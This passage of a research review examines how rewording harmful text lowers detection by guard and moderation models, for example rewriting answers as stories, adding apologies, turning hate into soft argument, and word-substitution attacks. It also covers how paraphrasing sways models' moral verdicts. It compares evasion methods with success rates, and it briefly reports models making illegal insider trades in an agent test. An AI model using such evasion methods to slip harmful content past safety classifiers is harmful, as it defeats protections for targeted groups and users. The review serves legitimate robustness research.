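Rewriting answers as stories caused the most missed harm. The false-negative rate rose from 12% to 36% for HarmBench's classifier, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. Llama Guard missed slightly fewer harmful answers but wrongly flagged more harmless ones. There were only 50 harmful answers, so WildGuard's increase amounts to five answers. The increase for HarmBench's classifier amounts to twelve, which is less likely to be due to chance. Rewriting answers as bullet points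 made almost no difference.

An apology can also make a harmful answer look safer. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) put an apology in front of an answer, left the rest unchanged, and asked 11 language models which version was safer, so the correct answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version 97 percentage points more often than the original. Command R favored the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost neutral. Making the answer wordier while keeping its meaning had less effect, and no model favored either version by more than 25 points.

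Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant note that chatbots commonly apologise when they refuse unsafe requests, so a model can learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety. The effect was smaller in a more realistic comparison between answers from two different chatbots, where the apology changed win rates by at most 15 percentage points. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

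### From open hostility to reasoned argument

Implicit hate is hard to detect even when nobody has rewritten it. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), ordinary prompting methods detected 42% to 59% of hateful texts, and a system of several cooperating models detected 75%.

Implicit hate speech is also difficult to produce by machine without changing the message. Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, asked GPT-4 to make 1,000 openly hateful tweets implicit while keeping the intent and the target. Only 375 remained after people checked the results. Five detectors trained only on explicit hate had macro-F1 scores between 0.55 and 0.76 on these texts. The researchers' own detector, which they had trained to give the same classification when its internal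 representation of style changed, scored highest.

Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, went further and turned open hostility into argument. They study what discourse researchers call soft hate speech, which uses no slurs or threats and appeals to shared values such as safety or tradition. Each text combines a common belief with a claim about a group. A mild equivalent is "Noise drives readers away from libraries. The chess players in ours are noisy." The reader supplies the missing steps, that the chess players harm the library and that whatever causes harm should be controlled. The reader then concludes that the players should be banned, although the text never mentions a ban.

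Su and colleagues took real hateful posts, used DeepSeek-V3.1 to identify the hostile conclusion of each, and generated an argument for it. They also made two vaguer versions of every argument, one that refers to the targeted group only indirectly and one written as a social media post with disclaimers and hints. The benchmark has 4,745 texts of each kind. The table shows the percentage of texts that detectors flagged, except in the last row, which shows the percentage of a sample in which most annotators could infer a hostile view.

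| | Open hostility | Argument | Group named indirectly | Disclaimers and hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained classifiers | 57.3 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5-mini | 87.3 | 53.1 | 33.9 | 37.2 |
| Four smaller language models | 91.1 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 26.5 |
| Three guard models | 70.4 | 35.1 | 37.7 | 17.8 |
| All twelve detectors | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |
| Annotators | | 85.0 | 76.0 | 64.0 |

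GPT-5-mini, the best detector on the vaguest texts, flagged only about half of them. Qwen3Guard-4B was an exception to the general decline. It flagged 58% of the openly hostile texts and 28% of the arguments, but 71% of the arguments that named the group indirectly.

The way Su and colleagues chose the texts exaggerates the fall in detection. They kept an openly hostile post only if at least 8 of 11 detectors flagged it, and several of those detectors were also in the final test. The arguments had to pass a filter made of two other classifiers. They therefore compared posts that were easier than usual to detect with arguments that were harder than usual to detect.

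Some of the missed texts were also not recognisably hostile. But if the sample is representative and the detectors flagged only texts in which people saw hostility, they still caught at most 51% of the hostile arguments, 43% of those with an indirect group name and 33% of those with disclaimers and hints. Texts that were not recognisably hostile therefore cannot explain all of the fall in detection.

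Su and colleagues also built harmless arguments in the same way, for conclusions such as that a group should be welcomed. On a mixture of both kinds, GPT-5-mini was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 95.1% on HateCheck. Annotators' majority votes matched the intended label in 85.7% of a balanced sample. A high score on HateCheck, which the newest models also achieve, therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can judge this kind of text.

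Su and colleagues also gave three of the smaller language models the unstated premise together with the text. Qwen3-4B's detection rate on the vaguest posts rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. They conclude that models recognise hate but fail to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because a premise such as "this group harms our community" is openly hostile by itself, and adding it may have turned the soft hate back into hard hate.

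### Whether the argument is still the same ethical problem

One of the original posts in *SoftHateBench* is about burning a Muslim woman's headscarf. The rewritten version says that public institutions often ban clothing that promotes a religious ideology, and that several secular states have rejected the headscarf. Both versions are hostile to the same practice, and a reader could take either as support for excluding the women who follow it. But the rewrite omits the violence and is close to an ordinary claim about public policy that people could dispute with evidence.

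The argument for treating the two as the same problem is that polite wording doesn't make a hateful message harmless, and may make it more persuasive. *Beyond Hate* (2026) offers some support. It labelled rude tone and intolerant content separately in a dataset of hateful memes, and found that the dataset's existing "hateful" label matched intolerance in 89% of cases and matched rudeness much less closely. If hate is defined by intolerance, removing the insults from an attack doesn't change its label as long as the intolerance remains. However, the existing label largely left out political intolerance, and the detectors tested in *SoftHateBench* did worst on politics and social class, where hostility is often expressed as a policy proposal.

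Su and colleagues call soft hate "policy-compliant". If a platform's rules prohibit only slurs, threats and direct attacks, a detector that lets the headscarf argument through has applied them correctly. The prompt for the general-purpose language models also prohibited calls for exclusion, so their misses are easier to count as errors. The trained classifiers and guard models received no such prompt and used whatever definition they had learned.

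Some implicit restatements keep the original offence. "It would be a shame if something happened to your chess set" contains no violent word, but it is still a threat, and a rule against threats should cover it. The headscarf argument, however, no longer threatens anyone. To tell such cases apart, annotators would have to judge each rewritten text under a written policy, without seeing the original. Su and colleagues asked whether a reader could infer a hostile view, which is a much easier standard to meet than breaking a rule.

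## Changes in storytelling and moral verdicts

Suppose someone writes that they read their sister's diary because they feared she was in trouble, and asks whether they were wrong. One reader blames the writer, while another blames both of them because the sister had been lying for months, though neither reader has overlooked anything. Similarly, a model that changes its verdict when the story is retold may have detected the same facts both times but weighed them differently, unlike a detector that misses a disguised insult.

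People often disagree about such stories too. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, showed 200 people posts from "Am I the Asshole", the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used. When the forum's top comment and a language model had both blamed the poster, participants still judged the poster not to be in the wrong 27% of the time. Flip rates don't require an agreed answer, but they measure only consistency, so a model that always blamed the narrator would score perfectly.

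*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) measured models' ability to notice moral issues separately from their ability to judge them. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of cases, with and without five kinds of noise in the text. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed largely the same when compared automatically for meaning. According to the paper, this comparison may have been too coarse to detect small moral shifts.

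### Verdicts that change without any edit

Some models change their verdicts between runs on the same text more often than others. When *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated identical moral questions after days or weeks, two Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% and 98.8% of the time, and a third model did so 85.6% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero does not reliably remove the variation. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which studied models that grade other models' answers, found flip rates at that setting from 0.13% for one model to between 5% and 10% for another. Averages can hide this variation. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning a similar grading test unchanged moved the overall score by about one point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes.

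To see how much edits add to this variation, van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 11 altered versions of each of their 2,939 stories. Three versions contained small edits, two were supposed to change the narrator, and six added a persuasive sentence. Four models from 2024 and 2025 judged every version, producing 129,156 judgments. The table shows how often the verdict differed from the model's most frequent verdict on the unaltered story. The first column gives the share of unaltered stories on which three runs did not all agree.

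| Model | Unaltered runs disagreed | Small edits | Change of narrator | Persuasive sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

The small edits probably changed some verdicts, though far fewer than the other alterations did. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the small edits had little effect beyond ordinary variation, but the first column overstates the noise in the others. It counts a story if any of three runs differs, whereas each altered story had only one chance to differ from the reference. If a model wavers between two verdicts, one extra run on the unaltered story would differ from the reference between a third and two thirds as often as the first column suggests.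 For GPT-4.1 that is at most 2.6%, compared with 7.3% after small edits.

Repeated runs also help to predict which stories are fragile. For 200 stories, van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 15 verdicts from each model and calculated the normalised entropy:

> *NE* = −(1 / log 5) × Σ *pₖ* log *pₖ*

Here *pₖ* is the share of runs that gave verdict *k*, and there are five possible verdicts. The entropy is 0 if every run agrees and 1 if the runs are spread evenly over all five. Twelve runs for one verdict and three for another give 0.31. At an entropy of about 0.05, the predicted chance of a flip after an alteration was 15% to 25%, and at 0.4 it was 35% to 55%. Many flips therefore came from stories whose verdicts already varied between runs before the alteration.

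Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable, and verdicts that blamed nobody or everybody were the least stable. The exact rates are unreliable because the study gives the flip rate for "no one at fault" as 54.0% in one place and 30.2% in another. In 42% of flips, the answer to whether the narrator was at fault, which matters most to the person asking, stayed the same. For example, a verdict could move from "the narrator is at fault" to "everyone is".

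### A new narrator or a new question

Changing the narrator flipped 24.3% of verdicts, the study's most striking result about the stories themselves, and 37.9% of the stories kept their verdict after the small edits but flipped after one of these changes. The 24.3% figure averages two rather different alterations. One retold the story in neutral, third-person language about "the main person" and flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The other, which flipped 21.3%, was labelled "first-person", although the original posts were already in the first person. It removed references to Reddit and the forum's slang, and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?" In the published example, the only change is that "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" becomes "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?"

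The instructions to the models apparently changed as well. The printed prompt for the original posts names the forum and uses its acronyms as labels, such as YTA for "You're the Asshole". Separate prompts for the rewritten posts introduce an "ethical dilemma" and use plain labels such as "At_Fault". The study describes the instructions inconsistently, as tailored to each format in one passage and identical in another.

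If the models received the separate prompts, the 24.3% combines the effects of a new narrator, a more neutral tone, the loss of the community's language and a different question. The small edits involved none of these changes, so the gap between 7.5% and 24.3% cannot be attributed to the narrator alone. The models have probably seen many of the forum's threads in training, and its acronyms alone might lead a model to judge as the forum does. The six-point difference between the two rewritten versions is a closer measure of the narrator's effect, but it also includes a change of tone and another change of prompt. Isolating the narrator's effect would require presenting both versions in equally neutral language with the same question.

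Isley and colleagues tested whether models favour the person who is asking. They rewrote 200 posts as stories about "Person A" and had newer models respond freely to both versions. A pair scored 1 if the model blamed the poster more in the third-person version, 0 if it blamed the poster less, and 0.5 if its judgment stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, so they did not favour the user.

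That result is compatible with many flips, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. If 24 of the 200 pairs moved one way and 24 moved the other, the average would be exactly 0.5. The published margins of error for Claude and Gemini suggest that between a tenth and a fifth of the pairs differed, assuming each post counted once.

Some scoring rules would also hide a change from "this was your fault" to "this was partly your fault". Isley and colleagues treated a response that called the poster "slightly" wrong as equivalent to one that condemned the same act outright. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) similarly counts partial or conditional blame as blame.

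### Whether the narrator is evidence

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's argument depends on the rewriting having left the conflict unchanged. Two reviewers checked 100 altered stories and both found the core conflict intact in every one. But the sample covered all 11 kinds of alteration, so it may have included fewer than 20 changes of narrator. The reviewers also looked for unintended changes, which one reported in 19 stories and the other in 8. These figures and their rate of agreement imply that they both flagged the same story only once. An alteration could also preserve the core conflict but change other details that matter for blame.

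One objection is that the speaker's identity is itself evidence. People who describe their own quarrels have a motive to leave things out, and a sensible listener allows for that. A neutral account seems more like established facts. Tone can matter too. Changing "I finally snapped at her, and I hate that I did" to "the main person raised their voice" removes both the build-up and the regret. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that a change of viewpoint can alter how responsible people seem, how clear their intentions are and how close they seem to each other, and that these changes can be morally relevant.

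The objection justifies some flips, but probably not most of them. If models were discounting a narrator's self-interest, a neutral version should usually make the narrator look better. In the study's "presentation" category, which apparently consists of these same rewrites, 1,852 flips moved the narrator into blame and 1,254 moved the narrator out of it. Allowing for self-interest would explain only the smaller group. The rewritten stories also did not state that a neutral witness had supplied the account. The loss of regret or anger better explains the flips towards blame, but it is an effect of tone and could occur without changing the narrator.

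The study did not have people judge both versions of a story, so how often they would change their verdicts is unknown. If they did so as often as the models, the flips would look like an ordinary feature of moral judgment. That would not help users much, since the advice they received would still depend on how they happened to write.

It is more reasonable to expect consistent verdicts when both parties to a quarrel ask for one. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) took 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault and paired each with a version told by the other party. The models had to judge each teller either at fault or not at fault. The table shows how often a model judged both tellers not at fault, through the developer API and the consumer app.

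| Model | Programming interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Clearing both sides is not necessarily a contradiction, although Klem and Peters regard it as one. The models could not answer that nobody was at fault, so a model that judged this to be the case would have to clear both. But this doesn't explain why the same model's rate of clearing both sides roughly doubled or halved depending on how people accessed it. Variation between repeat runs doesn't explain it either, since 91.4% of these results in the apps were the same in all three runs.

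A model's verdict on the same story also changes if the model is told to take a side. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), GPT-4o scored a set of dilemmas, with higher scores meaning less blame for the narrator. Its average score was 2.72 when it judged as an outsider, 3.30 when it imagined being the narrator and 1.82 when it imagined being the narrator's opponent.

### Sentences that plead for a verdict

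Six of the alterations in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study added a sentence to sway the verdict. Three of these counted against the narrator, who admitted guilt, reported that friends disapproved, or confessed to having done the same thing before. In the other three, the narrator denied doing anything wrong, reported that friends approved, or complained that the other party always behaved like this. Flip rates ranged from 9.1% for friends' approval to 12.1% for the confession. Friends' disapproval produced the largest shift in one direction, moving verdicts 4.3 percentage points towards blaming the narrator.

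Denying any wrongdoing raised the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 1.9 points. In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody. After Gemini replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic" in its explanation.

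Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. A simpler explanation is possible, because they also instructed Gemini to remove or replace any statement that conflicted with the new one. In another published example, Gemini deleted "I felt bad for blowing up", so the narrator lost remorse as well as gaining a denial. Many people would judge a remorseless narrator more harshly.

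It is also unclear whether a flip is a mistake when the added sentence contains information. "They've done this kind of thing before" is a claim about the other party's conduct, and ignoring it would be hard to defend. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept this and do not treat these flips as simple failures. A report that friends approve is weaker evidence because they may have heard only one side.

### How the question is asked

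The study also varied the format of the question for 1,200 of the original and altered stories. In the standard format, the model gave a verdict and then an explanation. One alternative reversed that order. Another moved the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task. The last sent only the story, with no instructions.

The study's headline figure for agreement between the structured formats was 67.6%. Average agreement was somewhat higher when broken down by model, from 71% to 78%. On the 100 unaltered stories in the sample, any two structured formats disagreed in 22.5% to 28.0% of cases. Moving the instructions flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, compared with 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

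Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that format matters more than anything else they changed, but their samples make that comparison unfair. They chose the 1,200 stories so that each of four verdicts was equally common in GPT-4.1's answers. Verdicts that blamed only the other party are the most stable, and they made up a quarter of that model's reference verdicts but 55.6% of all verdicts in the full dataset. A sample with a larger share of fragile verdicts will show more flips regardless of what is changed, and the repeat-run rates in the first table come from the full dataset.

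With no instructions, 55% of verdicts on unaltered stories differed from those in the standard format, and the share that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. These figures depend on another model, GPT-4.1-mini, which sorted the free-form answers into the five verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample of the answers agreed with each other 67.8% of the time, but with GPT-4.1-mini 47.5% and 55.9% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini put 40% of the answers under "no verdict", compared with 15% to 19% for the people. Agreement was much better on whether an answer blamed the narrator at all, so the direction of the shift is more believable than its exact rate. Across the three alternative formats, 1,715 verdict changes cleared a narrator who was blamed in the standard format, and 395 did the reverse.

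Longer reasoning made verdicts only slightly more consistent across formats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three structured formats for 67.8% of stories without extended thinking and 69.2% with it. DeepSeek's figure rose from 58.6% to 61.3% with its reasoning model.

Instructions about how a model should respond to the user can also change its judgment. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive to the user's perspective, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, meaning it now favoured the person asking. When the model wrote its answer first and revised the tone afterwards, the score was only 0.48.

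### Paraphrased dilemmas for AI agents

A verdict can also be an action. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine models the role of an agent that must choose between two defensible courses:

- An environmental monitor detects a chemical leak and can intervene at once or wait for approval.
- A support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer or hold back.
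- An agent at a financial company can answer a question about data policy directly or only link to the policy.

One study wrote five paraphrases of each scenario and combined each paraphrase with five levels of stakes. In a scenario about a leak, for instance, the stakes ranged from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. The study tested each model 100 times on each of the 25 combinations. A change in behaviour as the stakes rise can be reasonable. In a scenario about selling an upgrade, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in 96% of trials when it was cheapest and in 2% when it would cost half the customer's monthly pension. A change between paraphrases at the same stakes is much harder to justify.

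The largest such change was 99 percentage points, also for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which almost always took the action with one wording and almost never with another at the same stakes. GPT-5.4 reached 97 points, and Mistral Large, the model that changed least, reached 46. Chance cannot explain these gaps, since sampling alone would typically make five rates near 50% span about 12 points. But each figure is a model's worst result over three scenarios and five levels, so it reveals little about the effect of a typical paraphrase. As with paraphrases that flip guard models' labels, the result also depends on whether the new wording kept everything relevant. Libert and colleagues designed the paraphrases to keep it but describe no human check.

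Because they ran every version 100 times, they could separate the effect of wording from random variation, which a single run per story cannot do. Their stability score, *S*, starts with the variance of the five rates at each level of stakes:

> *s*² = Σ (*pₖ* − *p̄*)² / 4

Here *pₖ* is the share of trials in which the model took the action under paraphrase *k*, and *p̄* is the average of the five shares. Sampling alone would produce a variance of about *p̄*(1 − *p̄*) / 100, so they subtract that amount and count any negative result as zero. They average the remainders over the levels of stakes and calculate

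> *S* = 1 − √(average remainder / 0.30)

The largest variance that five rates can have is 0.30, which occurs when two are at one extreme and three at the other. A score of 1 means wording had no detectable effect. The following example uses invented rates and only two levels of stakes.

| Stakes | Rates under five paraphrases | Average | Variance | Expected from sampling | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
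| Low | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.0250 | 0.0021 | 0.0229 |
| High | 0.88, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 | 0 |

The average remainder is 0.01145. Dividing by 0.30 gives 0.038, whose square root is about 0.20, so *S* is 0.80. The rise from 30% to 90% as the stakes increase does not lower the score, because the formula compares paraphrases only within a level. The score can also be fairly high even when two wordings differ by 40 points.

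Libert and colleagues scored decisiveness separately because a model can be equally random under every paraphrase. In the data-policy scenario, six of the nine models scored below 0.20 out of 1, choosing each of the two actions about half the time on average. A single run of such a model is very weak evidence of what it will do next time.

### The insider-trading test

In a separate experiment, Libert and colleagues used a published scenario in which an AI trading agent can profit from an illegal tip. They tested seven models, mostly older ones, and varied details such as the company's name, the software tools' names and the wording of the messages. Llama 3.3 traded illegally in 0% to 88.7% of trials, and both extremes occurred when only the company's name varied. For three other models, the gap between the lowest and highest rates was 49 to 71 percentage points. Across those four models,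 changing the wording and sentence structure had much stronger effects than changing names.

Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never made the illegal trade in 27,000 trials. Libert and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may have a disposition against insider trading that holds whatever the wording. Or they may have learned in training to recognise this well-known scenario and refuse, in which case they might not refuse in an unfamiliar one. More trials of the same kind could not show which explanation is right, because every version kept the structure of the published scenario.

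The main experiment weakly supports the second explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, later models from two of the same product lines, had the two largest gaps between paraphrases in the new scenarios. But the comparison is loose because insider trading is plainly illegal, whereas Libert and colleagues wrote the new dilemmas so that both choices were defensible. A model with firm principles could respond consistently to the insider trading scenario but inconsistently to the dilemmas. A better test would use several paraphrases of an unpublished scenario with an equally clear violation.

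## Which changes reduce detection most

The fairest way to compare character, word and sentence changes is to apply them all to the same texts and test the results on the same detectors, as HateBench does for hate speech. Its word-level methods got the most texts past the detectors, and its character-level method got the fewest. But some of the altered texts were no longer hateful, and paraphrasing drops from the middle of the ranking to the bottom when those are excluded. Moral verdicts don't belong in such a ranking, because a changed verdict doesn't necessarily mean the model missed a problem.

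### Five methods on the same 120 texts

Shen and colleagues randomly drew 120 hateful texts from those that all three of their target detectors had flagged. Language models had written the texts, the newest being GPT-4. The detectors were Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and TweetHate, an open classifier trained on Twitter posts. All three are dedicated hate or moderation detectors, so the results do not show how well a general-purpose model instructed by a prompt would perform.

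DeepWordBug misspells influential words by swapping, replacing, deleting or inserting letters. The sentence-level method used the language model BLOOMZ-3B to paraphrase the entire text. The other three methods were TextBugger, PWWS and TextFooler. The table gives each method's attack success rate on each detector and its average number of queries per text across the three detectors.

| Method | Level | Perspective | OpenAI | TweetHate | Queries |
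|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Character | 78.2% | 72.8% | 75.8% | 103 |
| TextBugger | Character and word | 84.9% | 83.3% | 78.3% | 154 |
| PWWS | Word | 93.3% | 90.3% | 88.3% | 472 |
| TextFooler | Word | 96.6% | 97.4% | 97.5% | 253 |
| BLOOMZ-3B | Sentence | 82.4% | 93.9% | 83.3% | 16 |

TextFooler reduced detection most and DeepWordBug least on every detector, and the gap of 18 to 25 points between them is too large to attribute to chance. Smaller differences could be due to chance, because with only 120 texts, a rate near 80% has a margin of error of about 7 points. Paraphrasing, for example, ranked second on OpenAI's service and fourth on Perspective, where it was only 2.5 points behind TextBugger.

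The word methods reduced detection more than the character methods without changing more of the text. TextFooler altered 11% to 12% of the words and DeepWordBug 12% to 14%. Shen and colleagues compared each word's influence on the detector's decision before and after TextFooler's changes, and found that the substitutes had less influence than the words they replaced, despite having similar meanings.

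The word methods had more attempts, however, which may explain part of their lead. TextFooler used about two and a half times as many queries as DeepWordBug, and PWWS more than four times as many. Paraphrasing got 82% to 94% of the texts through with fewer than 20 queries each, so it would rank first by a wide margin in success per query.

### Whether the altered text is still hateful

A detector that misses an altered text has made a mistake only if the text is still hateful. Three of the HateBench researchers therefore checked 30 texts for each combination of method and detector, 450 in all, to see whether each was still hateful and still targeted the same identity group. Their agreement was 0.788 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

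In the next table, the first three columns show the share of texts that met both conditions. The last three multiply that share by the attack success rate to roughly estimate how often a method produced a text that was both missed and still hateful. This estimate is about 71% for TextFooler on Perspective (0.966 × 0.733) and about 29% for paraphrasing (0.824 × 0.348).

| Method | Still hateful, Perspective | Still hateful, OpenAI | Still hateful, TweetHate | Missed and hateful, Perspective | Missed and hateful, OpenAI | Missed and hateful, TweetHate |
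|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 76.0% | 87.5% | 81.0% | 59% | 64% | 61% |
| TextBugger | 84.6% | 88.5% | 100.0% | 72% | 74% | 78% |
| PWWS | 71.4% | 83.3% | 76.9% | 67% | 75% | 68% |
| TextFooler | 73.3% | 92.6% | 85.7% | 71% | 90% | 84% |
| BLOOMZ-3B | 34.8% | 44.4% | 39.1% | 29% | 42% | 33% |

The multiplication is only an illustration, because it assumes that the 30 texts are typical and that the first three columns describe texts that got past the detector. The second assumption is probably right, because the percentages fit counts such as 8 out of 23 for paraphrases on Perspective, which is what we would expect if the researchers excluded the texts that the detector still caught.

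The small samples are a bigger problem. If the counts were 8 out of 23 for paraphrasing and 22 out of 30 for TextFooler, the true shares could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 55% for paraphrasing and from 56% to 86% for TextFooler. The gap between those two methods is therefore probably real, but TextBugger's one-point lead over TextFooler on Perspective is too small to show a difference between them.

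Paraphrasing's figures fall most under this check, but the paraphraser may be the cause. BLOOMZ-3B is an old model with only 3 billion parameters. It refused none of the requests, but more than half of its successful rewrites dropped the hatred or its target. A better model might keep both, or it might soften the text or refuse the request. Even GPT-4 often failed when Zhao and colleagues asked it to make openly hateful tweets implicit. The low figures for paraphrasing therefore reflect one weak paraphraser and are little evidence about rewording in general.

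### When the target group disappears

When character and word methods made a hateful text no longer hateful, it was mostly because they altered the words that name a group. Those words often influence the detector most, so they are among the first to be changed. Suppose a policy protected chess players, and a program changed "Chess players are stupid people" to "Chess tournaments are stupid people". The new sentence is still rude, but it no longer attacks anyone for being a chess player. A hate-speech detector would be right to stop flagging it, although a detector of rude language might still have reason to flag it.

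Shen and colleagues therefore ran TextFooler again and prohibited it from changing any word that refers to an identity group.

| | Perspective | OpenAI | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 85.2% | 95.5% | 95.2% |
| Still hateful | 95.4% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| Missed and hateful | 81% | 92% | 95% |

The restriction lowered the success rate on every detector, by 11 points on Perspective and about 2 on the others. But nearly all the texts that evaded detection were still hateful, so the estimates in the last row are higher than those for the unrestricted version (71%, 90% and 84%). This is the best evidence in HateBench that word substitution defeats these detectors, because the result cannot be explained by detectors correctly ignoring texts that no longer had a target.

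The restriction probably made TextFooler more of a threat even though it lowered the success rate, so raw success rates can be misleading on their own.

### The 2026 replication

In September 2026, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* reported a repeat of these experiments. The researchers ran the five methods on the original 120 texts, on 120 others from the same benchmark, and on 120 from a new collection they had generated with the same prompts. OpenAI had retired its older moderation model, so they used the September 2024 version of its successor. The table gives success rates averaged over the three detectors.

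| Method | As first published | Same texts again | Other texts from HateBench | New collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 76% | 75% | 68% | 74% |
| TextBugger | 82% | 80% | 75% | 78% |
| PWWS | 91% | 89% | 85% | 86% |
| TextFooler | 97% | 98% | 93% | 95% |
| BLOOMZ-3B | 87% | 88% | 84% | 86% |

The order of the methods is nearly the same in every column. TextFooler reduced detection most for all three detectors on all three sets of texts. PWWS and paraphrasing are so close on the other texts and the new collection that neither is clearly second.

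Attacks succeeded less often on the other texts from HateBench, and the replicators attribute this partly to bias in the original sample. Shen and colleagues selected texts that OpenAI's older model scored at 0.055 or higher, but during the experiment they counted a text as missed if it scored below 0.37. Six of the 120 texts therefore counted as missed before anyone altered them. The sample also contained too few texts from jailbroken models, which a prompt had led to ignore their safety training. These texts made up 83% of the sample but 95% of the pool it should have represented.

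The mismatched threshold probably affected the results less than it seems. The published rates for OpenAI's service fit a total of 114 texts, not 120, which suggests that the six borderline texts were left out of the calculation. The mismatch also applied only to OpenAI's detector, yet success on the other texts fell by an average of 6 points on Perspective and TweetHate. Borderline texts may have been easy for every detector to miss, but six of them could account for at most 5 points. Ordinary variation between two samples of 120 texts could explain the rest. The replication reports a significance test that seems to rule out chance, but the test treats 12 success rates as independent evidence although they all come from the same two sets of texts.

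The new collection is a weaker test of whether the findings hold for newer material. The researchers added three recent models to the original six, but GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced no hateful texts, and neither did GPT-4 this time. All the hateful texts therefore came from older or smaller models. GPT-5-mini labelled the texts, and when people checked a sample, about a fifth of those labelled hateful were not. A few of the 120 starting texts may therefore have been harmless, although all three detectors had flagged them.

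### OpenAI's newer moderation model

Because both models received the same 120 texts, the replication can show whether OpenAI's update helped.

| Method | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 72.8% | 71.1% |
| TextBugger | 83.3% | 77.2% |
| PWWS | 90.3% | 86.0% |
| TextFooler | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| TextFooler, group names unchanged | 95.5% | 82.5% |
| BLOOMZ-3B | 93.9% | 92.0% |

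The newer model was about 4 points more robust on average, but character changes still succeeded in 71% of cases on these texts, 67% on the other HateBench texts and 76% on the new collection.

Most of the improvement came against the restricted version of TextFooler. The unrestricted version did slightly better than before, but it needed 310 queries per text, up from 222. In a small check, only 7 of 10 texts it altered were still equally hateful. According to the replication, the newer model may have been right not to flag texts whose target had disappeared. All 10 texts checked for the restricted version were still hateful, so its 13-point fall is better evidence that the model had improved.

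Even that fall may partly reflect a change in the scoring scale. The replication applied the threshold of 0.37 to the newer model too, although OpenAI warns that scores can shift when it upgrades the model. The researchers also found that the newer model's performance depends heavily on the threshold. If it simply gives higher scores than its predecessor, it will seem more robust at the same threshold but also flag more harmless texts.

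The replication also repeated the hatefulness check, with only 10 texts for each combination. For character and word methods, 70% to 100% of the texts were still as hateful as the originals, similar to the earlier result. For paraphrases, the result was very different on two of the detectors.

| Paraphrases still hateful | Perspective | OpenAI | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateBench | 34.8% | 44.4% | 39.1% |
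| Replication | 30% | 70% | 80% |

The effect of paraphrasing is the least settled part of the comparison. With the higher figure, the estimated share of TweetHate paraphrases that are both missed and still hateful rises from 33% to 71%, which would put paraphrasing roughly level with the other methods. The paraphraser and its instructions were the same both times, but different people judged the paraphrases, and ten texts are too few to decide between the two results. Automatic similarity scores can't settle the question either. In the replication, the paraphrases for all three detectors had nearly the same average similarity to the originals (0.54 to 0.55), but the share that people judged equally hateful ranged from 30% to 80%.

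### Large differences within one level

HateBench has one purely character-level method and two purely word-level ones, so its ranking of levels only compares those three methods. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, tested a wider range of twelve methods against versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet that they had trained to recognise abusive comments. They allowed each method at most 500 queries per text. The table shows, for three collections of comments, the percentage of abusive comments that some of these methods got past the classifiers.

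| Method | Change | Wikipedia | Hatebase | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Synonyms | 82 | 83 | 98 |
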